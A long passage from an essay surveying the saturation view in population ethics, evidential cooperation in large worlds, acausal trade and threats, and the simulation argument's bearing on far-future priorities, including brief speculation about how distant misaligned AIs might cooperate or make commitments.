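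Forethought expects such reversals to be rare, because each experience affects only a tiny part of the range of possible types and the leveling off begins only after a huge number of near-copies exist. Aliens whose experiences are unlike ours wouldn't affect the value of ours at all. The Egyptians are therefore unlikely to change our rankings, but a vast number of civilizations might include enough near-copies of our experiences to do so.

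Forethought concedes that in an infinite universe, it is hard to see how we could produce any type of experience that no other civilization has. Adding to a type that is already full would be worth nothing, or an infinitesimal amount if we use hyperreal numbers to break ties. A reader commenting at Forethought argues that the view therefore makes the problems of infinite ethics much worse.

More disturbingly, if the badness of suffering also levels off, a misaligned AI that filled galaxies with a common kind of misery would do little additional harm, provided that enough of that misery already existed elsewhere. Forethought regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest objection to its view. Letting the badness add up without limit would avoid this result but bring back fanaticism about tiny chances of enormous suffering.

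In a reply to readers of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill distinguishes his proposal from the stronger claim that exact duplicates of an experience are a single experience. Bostrom discussed and rejected that claim in 2006. If it were true, and the universe contained exact copies of everyone Earth might produce, no future for Earth would add anything to the total.

### The total utilitarian's reply

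A total utilitarian can reply that distant populations we never affect change rankings only on non-separable theories, which they think are mistaken. On a separable theory, the background population cancels out when we compare futures, whether the distant aliens are happy, miserable or nonexistent. Critical-level utilitarians and prioritarians can give the same reply. In an infinite universe, the background may have no finite value to subtract, so the reply then depends on comparing the differences between futures directly.

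Separable theories have well-known problems. Total utilitarianism implies Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. A positive critical level avoids this, but implies that for any population of people in misery, some population of people with lives worth living would be worse. Average utilitarianism avoids both conclusions when it compares whole worlds, but Tarsney and Thomas show that it implies closely similar ones when it compares additions to a large background population. For example, if ten people already exist at welfare 10, it ranks adding one person at −1 above adding two people at 1, because the average would be 9 rather than 8.5.

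Average utilitarians can also be manipulated. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian, everyone in Andromeda is a total utilitarian, and the two galaxies can exchange only messages. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of tiny creatures with welfare close to zero, then send us the evidence. The background average would then be near zero, so we would rank our own futures almost exactly as the Andromedans do.

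## Cooperation between agents who never meet

In Tarsney and Thomas's example, the two galaxies could at least exchange messages. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that agents can cooperate without contact, as long as one agent's reasoning is a clue to the other's. If so, the choices of Earth's descendants could matter in places that no ship or signal from Earth will reach.

### Playing against an exact copy

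In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose cooperating gives the other player $5, and defecting gives you $2. Whatever the other player does, you get $2 more by defecting. Yet two cooperators get $5 each, and two defectors get only $2 each.

Now suppose that the other player is an exact copy of you in an identical room, and that you care only about your own money. Decision theories are accounts of what makes a choice rational, and three of them treat this case as follows:

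- **Causal decision theory**, which counts only what your act causes, recommends defecting, since nothing you do can cause your copy to cooperate.
- **Evidential decision theory**, which counts whatever your act is evidence for, recommends cooperating. If you cooperate, your copy almost certainly does too, so you can expect $5. If you defect, you can expect $2.
- **Functional decision theory** also recommends cooperating. It treats your choice as the output of a procedure that you and your copy are both running, and asks which output would be best for you.

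Functional and evidential decision theory can disagree in other cases. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) discusses an invented gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people like chewing gum, though gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, as do 99% of those who don't. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Functional decision theory recommends chewing, because the gene isn't running your decision procedure. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend not chewing, because chewing is a sign of the gene. Its defenders reply that if you decide based on the statistics rather than a craving, your choice reveals little about your genes.

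Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers you a closed box, or the closed box plus $1,000. She has already put a fortune in the closed box if she predicted you would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted you would take both. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers would take both, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% would take only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

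### Correlation, trade and threats

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) extends the reasoning about a copy of yourself to strangers. You help agents with other values because your choice is evidence that agents who reason like you, wherever they are, will also help others. You don't need to know who these agents are or help the same ones who help you.

Acausal trade requires each party to model a particular partner and to help it only if the model predicts that the partner would help in return. *Acausal trade* describes the simplest version, in which agents with separate goals sit in separate rooms and can't be sure that the others exist.

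The obvious difficulty is that each party has to predict a partner who is busy predicting it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *acausal normalcy*, points out that proofs can avoid this loop where simulations can't. Take two computer programs that can read each other's code, and let *x* be the statement that both cooperate. Each program cooperates if it can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. The reasoning then goes:

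1. Suppose there were a proof of *x*. It would easily extend to a proof of the weaker statement that if *x* is provable, *x* is true.
2. That weaker statement is exactly what each program is looking for, so both would cooperate.
3. A proof of *x* would therefore make *x* true.
4. The programs can follow steps 1 to 3 themselves. They have now proved what they were looking for, so both cooperate.

Logicians call the general result Payor's Lemma. Real civilizations can't read each other's code, so acausal trade is probably much more practical for superintelligent AIs than for people.

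An acausal threat uses the same kind of modelling. One agent commits that, unless a distant agent complies, it will do something the distant agent would hate. It relies on the target to work out that the threat exists.

### Oesterheld's argument

The main argument for ECL has four premises:

1. The universe is large enough to contain a vast number of other reasoning agents.
2. Some of them make decisions in a way similar enough to ours that our choices are evidence about theirs.
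3. Some of these agents have different values from ours, and they and we both care about what happens in regions that we can't reach.
4. Agents can find out roughly what the others value, and can sometimes promote it at a cost to themselves that is smaller than the benefit to the others.

Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and your region already contains very little. You could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to you, or create a society full of art, science and happy lives, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. One of those agents may care mostly about art and live in a region with plenty of art but also a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If she reasons as you do, your choosing to create that society makes it more likely that she will relieve the suffering in her region. If she does, both of you get more of what you want than if each had ignored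 the other.

The first premise is the least controversial. Oesterheld cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who says that the simplest and most popular model is an infinite universe. Such a universe would contain other civilizations no matter how rare life is.

### A hundred civilizations

Suppose there are 100 civilizations, and each can spend its resources on itself or on a compromise. Spending on itself is worth 1 to that civilization and nothing to the others. Spending on the compromise is worth 0.1 to each of the 100, including itself. Each civilization therefore gets 1 if they all spend on themselves and 10 if they all compromise.

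For a causal decision theorist, compromising gives up 1 to get 0.1. An evidential decision theorist also counts what the choice indicates about the other 99. If choosing the compromise raises the probability that each of them does the same by *d*, it is worth an extra 99 × 0.1 × *d*, so compromising pays when

> 0.1 + 9.9*d* > 1,

that is, when *d* is more than about 9%.

With more civilizations, a much weaker correlation is enough, provided each compromise is still worth 0.1 to every one of them.

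| Civilizations | Value of *d* at which compromising starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 million | 0.0009% |

Oesterheld relies on large numbers. If our decisions correlate with those of a billion agents, and our cooperation raises each one's probability of cooperating by 1 percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. But this helps us only if their cooperation benefits us, and some benefits have to be divided. If a compromise produces 10 units of value to be shared among a million civilizations, each gets a hundred-thousandth of a unit, and *d* has to exceed about 10% however many civilizations there are. Free riders also reduce everyone's share of benefits that have to be divided, though they don't matter for benefits that everyone can enjoy at once.

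Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes goods that don't have to be divided. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which no one else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. If they all choose the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of it, which by their own standards is a thousand times better than one galaxy of simulations.

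On Earth, everyone in this position would prefer to let others pay. ECL removes that temptation, because keeping your own galaxy for simulations is evidence that others are doing the same. It would even give a dictator who controlled all of Earth's resources a reason to spend on shared goods. According to Forethought, how good a reason it is depends on the ratio

> correlated agents who share your widely held values / correlated agents who share your private ones.

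The denominator matters because when you spend on yourself, your exact copies do the same, and you may value what they get. If nearly everyone you correlate with is a close copy, the ratio is near 1 and you gain little by compromising. The paper's contributors disagree about how large the ratio is.

### Whether correlation is a reason to act

Causal decision theorists can accept this arithmetic and still refuse to compromise. They reason that a civilization's choice doesn't affect what the others do, so it is always 0.9 better off spending on itself than compromising. No experiment could settle the matter. If you cooperate with your copy and receive $5, a causal decision theorist will say that your copy would have cooperated anyway, so you could have had $7 by defecting.

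Causal decision theory sometimes recommends committing now to cooperate later. Someone who knows that a machine will copy them tonight, and that they will play against the copies tomorrow, should commit today to cooperating, because that commitment will cause the copies to cooperate. But the aliens aren't copies of us, so no commitment we make now could cause them to do anything.

Someone unsure which theory is right might weigh the stakes under each. If *d* is 50%, compromising loses 0.9 according to causal decision theory and gains 4.05 according to evidential decision theory. They would then compromise if they gave evidential decision theory more than an 18% chance of being right, provided it makes sense to compare gains and losses across theories.

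### How closely aliens' choices could match ours

Oesterheld admits that there is no agreed method for measuring *d*, and evidence from humans isn't encouraging. In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited 20 friends to play a one-round game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, hoping they would realize that rational people in the same position would choose alike. Fourteen defected. Some of the six who cooperated did so for other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a journal to record him as a defector.

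Your choice is evidence about what other agents will choose only if they might choose for similar reasons. If you give to charity out of kindness, you learn nothing about what aliens who are weighing up evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) will do. The relevant agents are those who have considered this kind of argument and take it seriously, and they may be a tiny fraction of all agents.

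Another worry is that our decisions may correlate only with those of near-copies of ourselves, who would want the same things as us and so have nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that how agents decide is largely separate from what they value. For example, Brian Tomasik and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both think that decisions should take more than causal effects into account, but they have very different values. This shows that humans with similar views about how to decide can value different things, but it is much weaker evidence that our decisions correlate with those of minds that evolved on another planet.

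Our choices could even correlate negatively with some agents' choices, so our cooperation would make theirs less likely. Oesterheld doubts that this is common. If you learned that one alien had decided to cooperate, you would probably raise your estimate of how many others had.

Because there is so little basis for any particular value of *d*, the case for ECL is much stronger for goods that a vast number of agents value than for benefits that agents must divide.

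### Finding out what they want

We can't help distant agents without some idea of what they value, and small mistakes might matter. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so a future that reflected all of them except our dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, our guesses about them could be worthless.

Oesterheld thinks the problem is less severe for ECL, because we don't have to satisfy any particular species. If the values of evolved beings are spread fairly continuously, a guess that misses one group will probably please a similar one, but most guesses will please nobody if the values form small, widely separated clusters. He suggests leaving the details to our descendants, who will know much more, and concentrating on making sure they can reason well about cooperation.

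ECL also gives no weight to agents who care only about themselves or their own region, since nothing we do here could benefit them. Similarly, one participant in a discussion of *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs* concedes that ECL matters much less to people on Earth who don't care what happens beyond the region we can affect.

### When knowledge gets in the way

Learning more about the other agents can remove the reason to cooperate. In one of Oesterheld's examples, you are about to mail your decision to cooperate in a game with 19 similar players. A postal worker who predicts these games almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the others will defect. Your choice now gives you almost no evidence about theirs, so you defect. You then realize that the others defected because the postal worker had told everyone something similar.

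All the players would have done better if they had committed to cooperate before they reached the post office. Updateless decision theory generalizes this idea. Someone who follows it acts on the policy they would have chosen before learning the facts that now tempt them to depart from it.

The policy can be expensive. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An updateless agent still pays after seeing tails, even though it gets nothing in return.

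A strong civilization that meets a weak one might spare it because doing so is evidence that still stronger civilizations will spare those weaker than themselves. But a civilization that knows it is the strongest lacks this reason, since no stronger one exists. The second strongest can predict that the strongest won't spare it, so it lacks the reason too, and the same logic can repeat down the ranking. The argument for mercy works only if civilizations don't know their rank or are updateless.

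*Who's afraid of acausal trades* points out, however, that updatelessness helps agents use coordination that already exists but doesn't establish it between agents who had never thought about each other.

### Dividing the gains

Agents who all want to compromise may still disagree about which compromise to choose. Oesterheld imagines three players who together own two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally. The comparison below shows two possible divisions, with a cake of each player's less favored flavor counted as 1.

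| | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they start with | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One strawberry cake each to the first and second players | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Both strawberry cakes to the second player | 4 | 8 | 2 |

In both divisions, the first and third players get two vanilla cakes each. Everyone gains either way, but the first player prefers the first division and the second player prefers the second. The second division has the higher total score, 14 to 11. But the units are arbitrary, and multiplying the first player's scores by ten reverses the result.

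Oesterheld favors rescaling everyone's values so that they vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes, then weighting them impartially, but others defend different methods. If distant agents choose different methods, each may make sacrifices that the others value less than it expected. Goods that almost everyone wants are again the safest choice, because they are worth producing under most methods.

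### Norms instead of bargains

Critch thinks people pay too much attention to trades between two particular civilizations, and that it would be more efficient to work out what a great many civilizations would value and produce that. Civilizations could also settle on norms about what nobody should do. He suggests that moral philosophers have long attempted something similar by asking what anyone who reflected on how to behave would endorse.

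His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as skin, homes and national borders, which others should cross only with consent. On a cosmic scale, that would mean asking before visiting an inhabited planet or filling someone's region with copies of yourself. Almost any agent has some boundary it wants others to respect, so the norm doesn't depend on shared tastes.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked in a comment why civilizations wouldn't simply merge their values into one set of goals. Critch replied that merging is risky because a partner could exaggerate its preferences to get more than its share. Civilizations would need norms about when and how to merge before they could do it safely.

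Dai also suggested that most of the agents involved might be misaligned AIs that other civilizations created by accident. This is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes that cosmic norms will resemble human decency. AIs might respect each other's boundaries and still not care about beings too weak to bargain. Critch himself doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, and he doesn't think the norms make AI any less dangerous.

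### Threats and the race to commit

A target that never works out the details of an acausal threat can't respond to it, a weakness ordinary threats don't have. ECL also gives a further reason to refuse threats, because giving in is evidence that similar agents give in too, which would give agents everywhere more reason to make threats. Critch reports that worrying about acausal threats has harmed some people's mental health. He believes the frightening versions don't survive careful thought, and that people should ask which trades are normal and healthy rather than dwell on the worst ones.

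Advanced AIs might still blunder into conflict. Suppose two agents have to divide 10 units, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 10. If one commits to demanding 8 and the other works this out, the other does best by accepting 2. Each therefore wants to commit before thinking about what the other has done. If both demand 8 in this way, they get nothing. Researchers call this a commitment race. Agents in such a race have an incentive to make permanent decisions early, when they understand the situation least.

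Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have looked for ways to make failed threats less harmful. One is to give an AI a surrogate goal, such as preventing the destruction of a worthless object, and have it take threats against that goal as seriously as threats against its real goals. A threatener can then target the object instead, and if it carries out the threat, nothing of value is lost. This works only if the threatener believes that the AI really has the surrogate goal, and if the AI is no more willing to give in than before.

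The Center published Oesterheld's paper, but its *Overview* of work on ECL states that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

### How much more distant civilizations would count

In 2023, Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, estimated how much difference ECL should make. Let *f* be how much we already value a benefit to a random civilization, where the same benefit to our own values counts as 1. Let *r* be how strongly our choices correlate with those of civilizations that don't share our values, relative to those that do. With ECL, a benefit to a random civilization counts for

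> *f* + *r*(1 − *f*).

If *r* is 0, we correlate only with civilizations that share our values, so the ranking of futures doesn't change. If *r* is 1, a benefit to a random civilization counts as much as a benefit to us, which is Oesterheld's impartial compromise.

Finnveden guesses that *f* is about 18% and *r* about a third. Benefits to a random civilization then count for about 45%, which is two and a half times the original 18%. He thinks that on further reflection he would settle on a multiplier between 1.5 and 10, and he warns against taking the numbers seriously. The multiplier is largest for people who initially care least about distant civilizations. If *f* were 1% and *r* stayed the same, it would be about 34.

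These figures leave out cooperation with distant misaligned AIs. Finnveden thinks including it would at most double the value of helping distant civilizations, because such AIs probably aren't much more numerous than evolved species and we have less reason to expect them to think like us.

He applies the result to AI that turns out misaligned. Developers might be able to make it less spiteful and more willing to compromise, or stop it from making rash early commitments. In *Implications of ECL*, he adds that cooperating with distant misaligned AIs doesn't significantly reduce the value of alignment work. Oesterheld agrees that alignment would still matter even if every AI joined the same compromise, because the values an AI starts with help determine the compromise.

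### What cooperation does to the four outcomes

In the 100-civilization case, someone who accepts ECL weights benefits to the other 99 by *d*. The table applies this weighting to what a successor from Earth might do, without accounting for what aliens would do with any space the successor left free.

| What Earth's successor does | Value by Earth's own standards | Value with ECL | If *d* is 20% |
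|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, spends on itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aligned, spends on the compromise | 0.1 | 0.1 + 9.9*d* | 2.08 |
| Misaligned, pursues goals that nobody shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned, spends on the same compromise | 0.1 | 0.1 + 9.9*d* | 2.08 |
| Extinction, no successor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *d* is above 9%, a misaligned AI that cooperates ranks above an aligned civilization that ignores everyone else. This ranking assumes the AI would honor a compromise that includes human values, and it doesn't count the deaths of people the AI might kill in taking over. For a causal decision theorist, or anyone who thinks *d* is close to zero, aligned expansion for Earth's own benefit still ranks first.

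ECL also raises the value of leaving space to aliens. If aliens would recover 70% of Earth's territory and their use of it is worth 0.18 per unit by our values alone, extinction scores 0.13. With Finnveden's extra weight, it scores 0.32. A misaligned AI whose goals nobody shares still scores 0, so it falls further behind extinction. A misaligned AI could move ahead again if its goals resembled those of many distant AIs and we had reason to cooperate with them.

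A successor that makes acausal threats could rank below extinction, as could one that threatens its neighbors. Extinction leaves nobody to cooperate later, and a civilization that never expands beyond its home star has only that star's resources to offer.

Territory might matter less if universes much richer than ours exist. Dai (2018) argues in *Beyond astronomical waste* that total utilitarians should look for ways to do good beyond our own universe, for example by persuading whoever might be simulating us to let us out. If these opportunities are large enough and depend mainly on careful thought, a wise civilization around one star could be worth almost as much as one that held galaxies, and far more than extinction. But the chance of success may be tiny, and acting on tiny chances of enormous gains raises the problem of fanaticism again.

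## The simulation argument and the weight of the far future

Dai's idea of persuading our simulators to let us out is worth pursuing only if there is a fair chance that we live in a simulation. The best-known reason to think so is Bostrom's 2003 argument about ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of a civilization's own history, or variations on it, detailed enough for the people inside to be conscious. If most such simulations end before anyone inside could settle space, most people in our position may have no galaxies to settle.

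### Three alternatives

Bostrom argues that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost all civilizations at our stage die out before they mature enough to run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost no mature civilizations run many of them.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let *f* be the share of civilizations at our stage that reach maturity, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that a mature civilization runs. For each real history there are then *fN* simulated ones. If every history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

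> *fN*/(*fN* + 1).

Suppose that one in 100 civilizations matures (*f* = 0.01) and that each mature civilization runs 1,000 simulated histories (*N* = 1,000). There are then 1,000 simulated histories for every 100 real ones, so about 91% of people live in simulations. This fraction can be small only if *fN* is small, which means that hardly any civilizations mature or that mature civilizations run hardly any simulations. *N* could be enormous. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene (2018) cites a conservative estimate that one advanced computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second.

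Turning this fraction into a probability requires another premise, which Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle. If 91% of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no other information about whether you are one of them, you should be 91% confident that you are.

The argument doesn't show which of the three claims is true, but it rules out a combination that many people find natural, that our descendants will probably run many ancestor simulations and that we don't live in one. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, we have a significant chance of becoming such simulators only if we live in a simulation now. Greene reports that Bostrom recommends dividing our confidence between the three claims, which gives about a one in three chance that we live in a simulation. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes an estimate of about 20% to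 Bostrom.

### Shares and probabilities

*f* is the share of actual civilizations that mature. It is easy to misread as the probability that humanity will mature, and the difference matters a lot. Suppose that humanity is the only civilization, with a 1% chance of running 1,000 ancestor simulations and a 99% chance of running none. Someone who uses SSA, with everyone who seems to live in our century as the reference class, should put the chance of being in a simulation at just under 1%. Someone who uses SIA should put it at 91%, because the possibility with simulations contains 1,001 times as many people in our position.

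The philosopher Teruji Thomas defends the higher kind of answer without relying on SIA. He argues that if we live outside a simulation, we still have a reasonable chance of running a huge number of simulations, so the expected ratio of simulated people to others is very high. In this example it is 1% of 1,000, or ten to one. But someone persuaded by Bostrom's argument could instead lower that 1%, concluding that if we live outside a simulation, humanity will almost certainly never run any.

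### Objections to the argument

Bostrom assumes that a computer could have conscious experiences if it carried out the right computations. Greene says that most philosophers of mind accept this. He adds that simulated people could behave as we do only if their computations nearly matched those of a human brain. Someone who thinks computers can't be conscious should conclude that they aren't a computer simulation, since they are conscious themselves. But they should expect less from the far future, since most of the minds in Bostrom's estimates of its size are digital.

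A second objection is that our evidence about computing power comes from the world we see. If that world is a simulation, we may have no evidence about the computers outside it. David Chalmers replies in *Reality+* (2022) that if the evidence is sound, Bostrom's argument works, and if the evidence is badly misleading, a simulation is the most likely explanation. The second half of this reply is weak, because we might instead have misjudged how much computing a mind needs, in which case there may be no simulations at all.

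The objection also applies to the indifference principle. No future historian will know the exact pattern of scratches on your desk, so no ancestor simulation run by our descendants will reproduce it. Since you can see the scratches, it seems you can tell you aren't in one of those simulations. The best reply starts from what you should have expected before you saw anything. If there is one real Earth and nine simulated ones, each with its own scratched desks, a particular pattern is no more likely to appear on the real Earth than on any of the others. Seeing it therefore leaves the odds that you are simulated at nine to one.

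This reply depends on judging that the two kinds of world were about equally likely to begin with. That seems reasonable when the simulations closely resemble the real Earth, but much less reasonable when they differ greatly from it.

Simulators could limit the computing power they need by leaving out most of the universe and computing only what people notice. The same point answers many supposed disproofs from physics. In 2017, Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that ordinary computers can't quickly simulate certain quantum systems, and news outlets reported that we don't live in a simulation. But Greene points out that a simulation has to reproduce only our observations, and nobody has shown that those are too hard to compute.

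In 2025, the physicist Franco Vazza argued that simulating our universe would take far too much energy, and the physicist Mir Faizal and colleagues argued from mathematical undecidability that no computer could simulate it. The usual reply is that the simulators' physics could differ from ours. A program can also produce a finite set of observations without settling every mathematical question about the world it depicts.

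That answer keeps the possibility open but weakens Bostrom's reason for believing it. He gets his large values of *N* by estimating what computers could do under the physics we know. If the simulators live under other laws, we have no idea how many simulations they could run.

### Near-term good, many times over

In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Brian Tomasik examines how simulations would change priorities. He challenges the view that helping people and animals now is negligible next to influencing the far future.

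He expects most simulations to be short. Simulators could run a great many short ones for the price of a long one, and simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take at least a planet-sized computer. Suppose that you have one unsimulated copy and *N* simulated ones, all of whom make the same choices as you. If you work on the far future, only the unsimulated copy achieves anything, because the simulated ones have no far future. Call the expected value of that work *V*. If you help people nearby instead, every copy does some good, *s*, so the comparison is between

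> *V* and (*N* + 1)*s*.

Let *s* be 1 and *V* be a million. With 1,000 simulated copies, near-term help is worth 1,001 in total, and the far future matters about 1,000 times as much. With a billion copies, near-term help matters about 1,000 times as much as the far future.

The ratio is the same without counting copies. Someone who thinks of themselves as only one of the *N* + 1 people has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being the unsimulated one, so working on the far future is worth *V*/(*N* + 1). Helping now is worth *s*.

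The two methods give different answers when it is uncertain whether there are any simulations. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a billion simulated copies and a 99% chance of none. Someone who counts copies expects about ten million of them, so near-term help matters ten times as much as the far future. Someone who uses SSA and counts only themselves is 99% sure they are not in a simulation, so the far future matters nearly a million times as much as near-term help. Tomasik counts copies, as an evidential decision theorist would, so he thinks the argument matters even if the chance that we live in a simulation is quite small.

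### How much of the far future's lead survives

*V* and *N* aren't independent, because the computers that run the simulations are part of some civilization's far future. Tomasik's fuller model accounts for this. Let *M* be the amount of experience in a typical civilization's future, and *E* the amount on Earth over the next century or two. Let *F* be the share of *M* that goes into detailed simulations of planets at our stage. Each real planet then has *FM*/*E* simulated counterparts, and helping now is worth *E* + *FM* across the real planet and its counterparts.

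Two more quantities apply to work on the far future. *T* is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience, and *D* is a discount for how hard the far future is to influence. The value of far-future work divided by the value of near-term work is

> *MTD*/(*E* + *FM*) = *TD*/(*E*/*M* + *F*).

If nobody runs simulations, *F* is zero, and the ratio grows without limit as the future gets larger. Otherwise the ratio can never exceed *TD*/*F*, because doubling the size of the future doubles what is at stake there but also roughly doubles the number of simulated people whom near-term work would help.

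| Quantity | Tomasik's estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | 10,000 | A small part of future experience might be 100 million times as intense as ours |
| *D* | 1 in 1,000 | We often can't tell whether our efforts will help, and later generations or AIs may undo them |
| *F* | 1 in a million | Ancestor simulations might take one part in 10,000 of future experience, with 1% of those showing our stage |

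These estimates give a ratio of 10⁷ in favor of the far future. Without simulations, if *E*/*M* were 10⁻³⁰, the ratio would be 10³¹. Simulations therefore greatly reduce the far future's advantage, but it remains large.

Near-term help does more good only if *F* is larger than *TD*. On Tomasik's figures, *TD* is 10, and *F* is a fraction that can't exceed 1, so no number of simulations would make near-term help the better choice. But if future experience were no more intense than ours, and *D* were one in 100 million, near-term help would do 100 times as much good. Tomasik considers all these numbers very uncertain and favors a mix of near-term and far-future work.

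The right value of *D* depends on the project. Most of Tomasik's discount reflects the risk that later generations or AIs will override the values people promote today. He notes that preventing extinction is less vulnerable to this risk, so after accounting for simulations, it keeps a bigger lead over near-term work than trying to improve future values does.

The far future would still matter less than it seemed to before the simulation argument, even though some simulations might be long. A civilization can't simulate more experience than its computers can support, and Tomasik expects it to spend most of its computing power on other things. The simulated futures we influence would therefore probably contain less experience in total than the real ones.

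Incomplete simulations are a bigger problem for near-term work. Hanson describes a simulation of a single party, staged for one guest, in which the people outside are barely simulated. In such a world, sending money to a distant country helps nobody. Tomasik thinks that accurate simulations would usually include everyone on Earth, since your friends behave realistically only if they have realistic friends of their own. But he accepts that people may have many more copies in small simulations that need little computing power, which is a slight reason to favor helping those nearby.

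### Influence on the simulators' world

In the model, a simulated person's influence ends with the simulation. If Dai is right that we might persuade simulators to share their resources, that influence could extend much further. Suppose the unsimulated copy's future is worth *V*, and each of a billion simulated copies has a one-in-a-billion chance of redirecting resources worth the same amount. The simulated copies' combined expected gain would then also be about *V*.

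Tomasik considers a more modest version, in which simulators learn something useful from us, and finds it weak. Simulators who wanted scientific discoveries would do better to ask an advanced AI than to simulate a planet of primates. If they only want to see how civilizations develop, that gives us no particular reason to act one way or another. A single simulation among thousands would also teach them little, much as one answer adds little to a survey of 5,000 people. And they might use what they learned for ends we would hate.

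Only the last two points count against Dai's version, since persuading simulators doesn't require knowing more science than they do. Nobody has any basis for estimating the chance of success. Dai's proposal also needs a civilization with time to think, and simulated people won't have that if their world stops this century.

### Do we only seem to live at an important time?

People who work on risks from AI often believe that this century could settle what happens for billions of years. Will MacAskill used the simulation argument against this belief in a 2019 debate on the EA Forum about whether the present is the most influential time in history. Real people at such a pivotal time are extremely rare, but simulators might simulate that time many times over. Seeming to live at such a time is therefore some evidence of being in a simulation, where our influence would be much smaller than it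 looks.

Tomasik also expects simulators to take a special interest in civilizations that are about to settle space, because so much depends on what they do. If so, *N* is higher for us than for people in most other periods.

But the extra evidence from seeming important can easily make little difference to someone's probability of being in a simulation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody runs any simulations. Otherwise, there are 100 simulations of the whole world and another 10,000 that simulate only a famous president. Given that simulations exist, a bus driver should be 99% sure of being in one, and the president 99.99% sure. If neither revises the 60%, their overall probabilities are 39.6% and just under 40%. Likewise, once our century has many simulated versions, adding more because it seems important barely raises the probability that we are in one.

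The argument also can't show that our expected influence is small, because *V* may be large enough to make up for a low chance of having that influence. Tomasik himself got this result when he multiplied the terms together.

### Could we cause a shutdown?

If we live in a simulation, something we do might lead the simulators to end it. Greene thinks the most dangerous step would be to run ancestor simulations ourselves. Every computation inside a simulation has to run on the simulators' machines. If they simulate a billion Earths and each of those starts simulating a billion more, the demand for computing power has no limit. The simulators might then shut us down, as programmers today usually terminate a runaway process.

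The simulators could instead change our physics so that our simulations never worked, or our psychology so that we never wanted to run any. But if they were studying how human history might have gone, changes that large would ruin the data.

Greene illustrates the decision with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that runs millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs it too. Running the program is worth 1 to her if she lives outside a simulation and −1 if she lives inside one, while leaving it alone is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that she is in a simulation, running it is worth

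> (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*.

She should therefore run it only if *p* is below one half. But *p* depends on what she decides. If she decides to run it, the original Margaret probably did too, so she is almost certainly one of the millions of simulated Margarets. If she decides against it for reasons the original would share, there are probably no simulations for her to be in.

Under evidential decision theory, she should not run the program. Some causal decision theorists say that their theory gives her no stable answer, since each choice looks worse as she becomes more confident that she will make it.

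If the risk of shutdown deters most civilizations, as it does Margaret, very few of them run ancestor simulations, and we probably live outside one. One objection is that reckless individuals might still run simulations once the technology became cheap. Greene replies that every dangerous technology poses this problem, and that civilizations that last must have learned to control such technologies.

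Real simulators might allow several layers of nesting or reward us when the simulation ends. Greene compares hopes of a reward to speculative theology. He doesn't think these uncertainties make the experiment acceptable, since physicists wouldn't run a particle collider that had even a 0.001% chance of destroying the world unless the benefits were extreme.

Greene applies similar reasoning to experiments that look for signs of a simulation, which he likens to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. In 2012, Beane and colleagues proposed searching the highest-energy cosmic rays for traces of a grid underlying space. Finding none would prove very little, since a better simulation would hide its grid. But evidence of a grid might change human history so much that the simulation no longer served its purpose.

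### Whether AGI makes shutdown more likely

Greene's argument doesn't apply to AGI in the same way. A computer that proves theorems, or even one that runs billions of blissful minds, needs a limited amount of computing power that simulators could plan for. Nested simulations don't have that limit. But Bostrom suggested in 2003 that simulating even one highly advanced civilization might take too much computing power, in which case we should expect our simulation to end just before we become one. AGI could bring us to that point quickly.

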